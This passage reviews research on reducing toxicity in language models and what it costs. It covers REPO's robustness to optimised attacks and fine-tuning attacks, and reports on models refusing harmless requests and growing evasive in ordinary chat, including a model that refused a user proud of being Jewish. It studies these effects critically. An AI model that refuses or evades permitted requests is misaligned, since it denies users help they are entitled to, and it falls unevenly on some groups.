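$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|s_r|}\sum_t \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^t_{\text{ref}}(s_r)\,\|\,\pi^t_\theta(s_r)\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_t \log q_t(s)\right]$$

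- $s_r$ is a prompt with its civil continuation, and $s$ is a prompt with either continuation. $|s|$ is the number of tokens.
- $\pi^t$ is the model's set of next-token probabilities at position $t$.
- $q_t(s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label, toxic or civil, at position $t$.
- $\alpha$ sets the balance between keeping the original behaviour and erasing toxicity.

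If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 99%, its loss at that token is about 0.01. At 50%, which is no better than chance, the loss is 0.693. The language model is trained to raise the loss towards 0.693, where the discriminator can no longer separate toxic from civil text using the activations. Making the activations for civil text resemble those for toxic text would also raise the loss, but the anchoring loss penalises that, so the toxic activations have to move towards the civil ones.

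This should affect what the model writes, because the model computes next-token probabilities directly from the last block's activations. If the activations after an insult matched those after a polite phrase, the model would continue the insult as it would the polite phrase.

The formula also implies that REPO trains the model mainly on what to do once toxic text has begun. Both continuations follow the same prompt, and activations in these models depend only on the text so far, so the discriminator can't tell the continuations apart until their text differs. Any effect on whether the model starts an insult therefore has to be indirect. This focus may suit the challenge subset particularly well, since many of its prompts are already abusive.

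### REPO under attack

The team put REPO through the same attacks as DPO. The table shows average toxicity on the challenge subset.

| | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| After REPO | 0.206 | 0.215 |
| Under the optimised attack | 0.208 | 0.217 |
| With the average shift in activations removed | 0.308 | 0.217 |
| After further training on ten toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.257 |

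The optimised attack had almost no effect on either model. The GPT-2 result is more impressive because the same attack had raised the DPO version's toxicity to 0.660. Text chosen by an attacker is unlikely to make the untuned model less toxic, so that model's score under attack was probably at least 0.513. If so, REPO removed at least 59% of the toxicity under attack, about the same as the 60% it removed without one, and the reduction carried over fully. The Gemma result is less informative because the attack barely worked on any of the Gemma versions.

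Part of this success may come from acting on activations. The team also tested two older methods that do this, representation misdirection and circuit breakers, on GPT-2 medium. The attack raised their toxicity scores by 0.026 and 0.061, less than it raised the scores of NPO and DPO, which act on output probabilities. But the two older methods had reduced toxicity much less to begin with, so under attack both still had higher toxicity scores than the NPO version.

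Further training on ten toxic examples did more damage, raising the toxicity score of the circuit-breaker version of GPT-2 medium to 0.678, well above the untuned model's. REPO did better, but its score still rose from 0.206 to 0.294, reversing 29% of its original reduction in toxicity. For DPO, the figure was 46%.

Editing the activations to remove the average shift that REPO had caused restored even more of GPT-2 medium's lost toxicity. It brought back 33%, slightly more than the 31% for DPO, so "erasure" is too strong a word for REPO's effect on this model. Gemma held up much better. The edit had almost no effect on it, and the ten examples restored 15% of its lost toxicity.

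How much REPO can erase depends on what the discriminator can detect. In GPT-2 small, a one-layer discriminator lowered toxicity on the challenge subset from 0.512 to 0.240, and a two-layer one lowered it to 0.191. The one-layer network presumably missed some differences between toxic and civil text, so training did not push the language model to remove them. A larger discriminator might detect more of these differences.

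The evidence covers only two small models that had not learned to follow instructions, so the tests don't show what happens when someone asks a model for abusive text. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues say that they chose small models to study the internal changes in detail, and that the method should scale.

The researchers who developed REPO also chose the attacks used to test it. They argue that a model that resists an attacker with access to the untuned model is likely to resist weaker attacks. But an attacker with that access may still search ineffectively. Their attack looks for text that makes the tuned model's activations resemble the untuned model's, and a different way of eliciting toxic output might work better. Standard optimised attacks seemed ineffective against representation misdirection until other researchers adapted the search to it. A convincing test of REPO would let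 people outside the team design an attack specifically against it.

### Intervening during generation

Some methods from 2026 act while the model generates text and leave its weights unchanged. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) makes small changes to the prompt's embeddings, much like those in CAPO but with the opposite aim. The software generates a continuation and scores it with a toxicity classifier. If the score is 0.5 or more, it tries random changes to the embeddings, estimates which direction lowers the score, and moves the embeddings a short way in that direction. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5 or it has done ten rounds.

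On the challenge subset, this method cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 63.9% to 0.3%, with three low-temperature samples per prompt. The drop is less surprising because Perspective API was used both to determine when to stop and to grade the result. When Saglam and Kalogerias graded the output with Detoxify instead, their method still compared well with others. But it would not catch abuse that the guiding classifier misses.

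One of the three benchmarks, AttaQ, consists of adversarial questions written to draw harmful answers. The untuned models already showed little toxicity on it, so it was not a demanding test, and none of the benchmarks contains optimised attacks. An attacker might also look for prompts whose toxic replies get low scores, which is a different task from defeating preference tuning.

### Editing weights and rewriting data

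Researchers can also remove toxic directions from a model without training it. *Projecting Out the Malice* compares activations on toxic and civil sentences, finds the directions in which they differ, and keeps those that make words on a list of swearwords and slurs more likely. It then edits the weights so that they add nothing to the activations in those directions. The main tests use RealToxicityPrompts and a multilingual set of similar prompts, so they cover provocative text but not attacks. A word list is also a poor way to find directions that produce veiled insults. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), which also intervenes in a limited set of directions, measures toxicity on the challenge subset.

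*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) finds that editing a model's weights reduces toxicity reliably only in certain models and languages, and only with carefully chosen settings. In some apparent successes, the model had begun to produce degenerate text, which a toxicity classifier scores as non-toxic. The paper tests robustness to changes in settings, goals and language rather than to hostile prompts.

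Other researchers change the training text. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite hateful posts in civil terms while keeping as much of their meaning as possible. They used a second, smaller model trained on the hateful posts to identify which words to make less likely during rewriting. They then fine-tuned four models on the rewritten text and tested them on ToxiGen.

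For the kinds of hate covered in the rewritten posts, toxicity probability fell by 67% to 80%, depending on the model. For hate against disabled people, which the team had left out, it fell by 53% to 77%. The reduction carried over well to this new target group, but Shao and colleagues report no test with adversarial prompts. Their experiments also don't test their claim that the method can stop models learning toxicity in the first place, because all four models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text.

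Another option is to train on better preference pairs. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, a model writes its own pairs. It checks its output for words it has previously associated with toxicity, judges whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it. DPO on these pairs reduced the share of toxic replies to 4,000 ToxiGen prompts by 44–76% in four instruction-following models. The training prompts also came from ToxiGen, and the test contained no attacks on the tuned models. Even without attacks, the score of the most toxic reply fell only slightly, from 0.94–0.97 before tuning to 0.90–0.92 after.

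## What the reduction costs in capability, fluency and willingness to answer

A model that becomes less toxic may also lose knowledge or reasoning ability, write less fluent or varied text, decline harmless requests, or serve some groups of users worse than others. Researchers measure these problems with different tests, and a model can do well on one while failing badly on another. An overcautious model can score well on a mathematics exam, for instance, because the exam contains nothing it would refuse.

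### How far the model has to move

In DPO, the constant $\beta$ sets how closely the tuned model stays to the base model, and so how much toxicity training can remove. Suppose 20% of a base model's replies to a prompt are toxic, and the reward is 1 for a civil reply and 0 for a toxic one. The exact solution behind DPO then gives a toxicity of

$$p_{\text{after}} = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

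| $\beta$ | Toxic replies after tuning | Divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.22 |

Divergence here means $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, which PPO's objective penalises. It levels off at $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$, the value reached by removing every toxic reply while keeping the civil ones in their old proportions. If a real model diverges further than that, training has changed something besides toxicity, such as its style or its willingness to answer. Divergence measures the size of these changes regardless of their effect on quality, so we can't tell from it whether the text got worse.

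Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, measured both toxicity and how far the tuned model diverged from the original. They tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B on pairs of its own continuations of fairly toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using six values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity at any of these values. Their variant cut it by almost half without making the model diverge too far from the original.

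The variant subtracts an offset from the margin in the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l) - \log g\big)$$

Here $g$ is the difference between the two replies' classifier scores. At the start of training, each pair's weight in the update is $g/(1+g)$, instead of 0.5 for every pair. A gap of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.47, and a gap of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.05. Pairs with nearly equal scores therefore hardly affect the model, which fits the evidence that preference pairs work best when they differ clearly in toxicity.

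With 10,000 pairs, plain DPO nearly caught up. It is odd that 1,000 extra pairs made so much difference, and the results may vary a lot between runs. More data can also make a model diverge much further. When the researchers tuned another model to write positive film reviews, increasing the data from 7,500 to 10,000 pairs raised its divergence about tenfold.

### Fluency and variety

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

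$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers measure either the tuned model's perplexity on ordinary human text or a different model's perplexity on the text that the tuned model writes, and the two figures are not comparable.

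Li and colleagues used a separate multilingual model to score continuations in 17 languages, before and after DPO on English pairs. They also measured variety as the proportion of distinct word sequences among each prompt's continuations. The table gives this proportion for two-word sequences.

| Model | Perplexity, before → after | Change | Distinct word pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
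| mGPT (1.3B) | 18.7 → 23.7 | +26% | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 18.6 → 25.4 | +37% | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 19.1 → 21.6 | +13% | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 14.3 → 17.0 | +19% | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 → 19.9 | +22% | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 15.8 → 18.3 | +16% | 0.781 → 0.660 |

Perplexity rose in every model, and most in mGPT and the smaller BLOOM, whose toxicity had also fallen most. Some of the rise may not reflect a loss of fluency. Perplexity is scored on the continuation given the prompt, and after a threat, more threats are easier to predict than a quotation from a press release. A grammatical change of subject would therefore raise perplexity. Human ratings could separate changes of subject from losses of fluency.

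The loss of variety is harder to dismiss. It was largest in Aya-23 and clear in both Llama models, but did not appear in BLOOM at either size. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that preference tuning pushes models towards one style of text. Adapters alone can't be the cause, because the larger BLOOM model was also trained with adapters and its output stayed as varied as before.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues instead measured how well their tuned models predicted Wikipedia text. GPT-2 small's perplexity was 28.0 before tuning and 28.2 after REPO, their erasure method, which penalises drift from the original model on civil text. When they trained the same model only to predict the civil continuations, without that penalty, its perplexity rose to 45.8 and its toxicity hardly fell. REPO also raised perplexity on toxic continuations, from 18.1 to 70.8, but this is the intended effect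 of detoxification rather than a loss of useful capability.

### Knowledge, mathematics and following instructions

Alami and colleagues report in their abstract that safety training reduced Falcon 11B's general abilities, "particularly in math", but they write in their results section that scores stayed in the same range. The table shows four of the ten methods they give scores for, including noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which they recommend as the best balance between safety and ability.

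| Test | Before | DPO | Robust DPO | IPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.387 | 0.373 | 0.387 | 0.274 | 0.371 |
| Mixed difficult tasks (BBH) | 0.426 | 0.428 | 0.414 | 0.412 | 0.435 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 0.286 | 0.293 | 0.300 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 0.425 | 0.400 | 0.427 | 0.394 | 0.441 |
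| Broad knowledge (MMLU-PRO) | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.262 | 0.261 | 0.262 |

The mathematics score fell with nine of the ten methods, so the decline may well be real. But the untuned Falcon model solved only about 12 problems in every 1,000, and DPO reduced that to 4. These scores are too low to show much about how tuning would affect a model that can solve most of the problems. MMLU-PRO scores rose slightly with all ten methods.

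The only large loss was in following instructions, where IPO reduced the original score by 29%. IPO and robust DPO reduced toxicity the most, but robust DPO caused no loss on that test, so a large reduction in toxicity evidently doesn't require one.

Other tests of knowledge also show little change. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that Gemma 2B scored 41.8% before tuning and 42.2% after DPO. They left out their GPT-2 models because models that small do little better than guessing. Li and colleagues ran three tests in four languages on the larger BLOOM, and no score moved by more than 0.7 percentage points. But BLOOM scored only 27–29% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so the tests on which it scored higher are better evidence that it kept its abilities.

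All of these results come from models that are weak by current standards, and most of the tests are multiple choice. A tuned model has more chances to go wrong in a long chain of reasoning.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a model learns to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests with one of two kinds of reply. One was a flat refusal after a short, fixed piece of reasoning. The other, from the SafeChain dataset, had long reasoning.

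| Stage | Accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then fine-tuned on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The refusal data contained no ordinary problems, so the model may have learned to give only brief reasoning on every prompt.

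One result from Huang and colleagues doesn't fit the trade-off they describe between ability and safety. In another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful replies rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost ability without becoming safer, so at least some of the damage comes from the training procedure.

The paper's measure of harm can also count replies that abuse nobody as harmful. In one example, a user asks for a Spanish swearword and the model supplies it. The classifier labels the reply hate speech and offensive language, and the paper treats the question as malicious, though a learner of Spanish could ask the same thing. Some of the measured improvement in safety may therefore be over-refusal.

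This was also supervised fine-tuning on refusals, with no preference pairs. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, show that the loss can largely disappear even with the same short refusals. They used LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of weights:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

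The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can have, and $\alpha$ scales the size of that change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training can adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter can adjust only 8,192. Rank 1 was enough to make models of 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, and their reasoning scores stayed close to those of the original models in most tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that refusing requires a change in very few directions, and that full training disturbs many others that reasoning depends on.

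They did not test attacks, and they found that adapters worked less well on a model trained only to follow instructions. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that adapters add safety to instruction-following models and preserve their performance. Adapters may also reduce toxicity less than full training does, as Li and colleagues found with BLOOM.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and reasoning problems. At each step they calculate two gradients, the directions in which to change the weights for safety ($g_s$) and for reasoning ($g_r$). If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

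$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\, g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-2, 3)$, the corrected gradient is $(0, 3)$. The correction removes the part of the safety update that conflicts with reasoning and leaves the rest unchanged.

Average scores on five general tests went from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Sun and colleagues overstate this result when they say it effectively eliminates the safety tax, since the 7-billion model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7 and their proof rules out harm only to a first approximation. Still, even ordinary PPO and GRPO lowered these two models' average scores by only about 1 to 4 points, far less than Huang and colleagues' short refusals lowered theirs.

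Work on such remedies now usually starts from *Safety Tax*. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several other remedies, including freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that remedies reduce the loss, but a slight one remains.

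### Evasive answers

A model can also avoid toxicity by saying very little. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, tested this with Llama 2 7B on ordinary conversations and on 772 hostile dialogues in which crowd workers had tried to draw harmful replies from a chatbot. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was toxic, evasive (such as "I don't know" or "I don't understand") or coherent.

| Training | Toxic, hostile dialogue | Evasive, hostile dialogue | Evasive, ordinary chat | Coherent, ordinary chat |
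|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.7% | 35.1% | 9.4% | 91.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 23.7% | 81.5% |
| SFT with toxic dialogues | 13.3% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 98.5% |
| SFT with toxic dialogues, then DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 87.7% |
| SFT with toxic dialogues, then adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 2.7% | 98.0% |

To see how much evasion contributes, one can split toxicity into two factors:

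$$T = a \times t$$

Here $a$ is the share of prompts the model really answers, and $t$ is the share of those answers that are toxic. If a model refuses everything, $a$ is 0 on every kind of prompt, so its reduction in toxicity appears to transfer perfectly.

In the first two rows, DPO lowered $a$ from 64.9% to 44.0%. If the model had become evasive at random, and no evasive reply counted as toxic, toxicity would have fallen from 4.7% to about 3.2%. It fell to 0.1%, or about one reply in the whole test. So DPO must also have made the remaining answers less toxic, or made the model evasive mainly where it would otherwise have been abusive. The second effect would be reasonable on its own, but evasive replies also more than doubled in ordinary chat, where there was almost no toxicity to prevent.

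Kim and Lee think an evasive reply is a safe compromise when it is unclear why one training reply was better than the other. Llama 2 Chat chose the preferred replies, and its own caution may also have added to the evasiveness.

The proposed alternative, adversarial DPO, gives the model a clearer example of what to avoid. It first fine-tunes the model on toxic dialogues with a special marker, so that the model can produce toxic replies on demand. Preference tuning then pushes the model away from those replies as well as the ordinary rejected ones. Evasiveness stayed almost unchanged, but the model still gave about nine toxic replies in the hostile test, compared with one or two after plain DPO from the same starting point. Each result comes from a single training run.

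### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), over-refusal starts with the training data. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and a model trained to refuse them can learn to treat that wording as a reason to refuse.

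Two common tests are XSTest, which matches safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran these and two other tests on 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench, which also has a toxic portion.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe replies to toxic prompts |
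|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated. A sample this small could miss a moderate correlation, but a model can do well on both, as Qwen did, or badly on both, as Airavata did. The audit compares finished models, so it can't show how much preference tuning added to any model's over-refusal.

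Comparisons between defences show more directly that a model can seem robust because it refuses so many prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, selected because popular models tend to refuse them. The model refused 53% of them before defence training, 66% after the paper's own method, and 99% after latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training. Attacks succeeded about equally often against both defended models, so attack success alone would not have revealed the difference in refusals.

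Adding harmless examples to the training data reduces refusals of harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused 3% of harmless XSTest prompts before safety training and 42% after it. With harmless examples in the mixture, it refused 10%, and average safety fell only from 99% to 96%. It still refused 39% of test prompts from FalseReject, the dataset that supplied those examples. The version that kept its reasoning scores so well appears to be the one that refused 42% of the XSTest prompts, since its safety scores are the same, and its mathematics results did not reveal this problem.

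Some researchers use a single score to measure both failures to refuse harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), which finds pronounced over-refusal in most safety-trained reasoning models, uses an F1 score. Its test set has about 310 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would score only 0.55 out of 1. But the harmless requests are everyday instructions, so a model that refuses harmless requests only when they sound alarming could still score well.

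### Dialects and minority identities

Average scores can hide a loss of quality that falls mostly on some users. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four older methods, none of them preference tuning, on GPT-2 medium. With PPLM, which steers activations during generation, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that named minority identities.

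Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent white-aligned tweets. With GeDi, which steers the output with a second, smaller model, the ratio reached almost 400 at the strongest setting. Human raters also found continuations of African American English prompts worse in topic, fluency and style. With every method, continuations tended to change the subject.

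Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. All four methods used training comments in which the dialect and the names of minority groups are overrepresented among those labeled toxic. Preference tuning could have the same problem if a classifier trained on such comments is used to produce or choose the pairs. Lee and colleagues, for example, used a probe trained on Jigsaw comments to steer the rejected replies in their widely used pairs. The penalty for drifting from the base model might limit the damage. Measuring perplexity on Xu and colleagues' matched tweets before and after DPO would be a direct test.

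More recent models still treat groups unequally. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond and warned about discrimination. The rate of unsafe replies to toxic prompts also varied by group. The highest for any group in any of the models was Airavata's 9.0% on prompts about people with mental disabilities.
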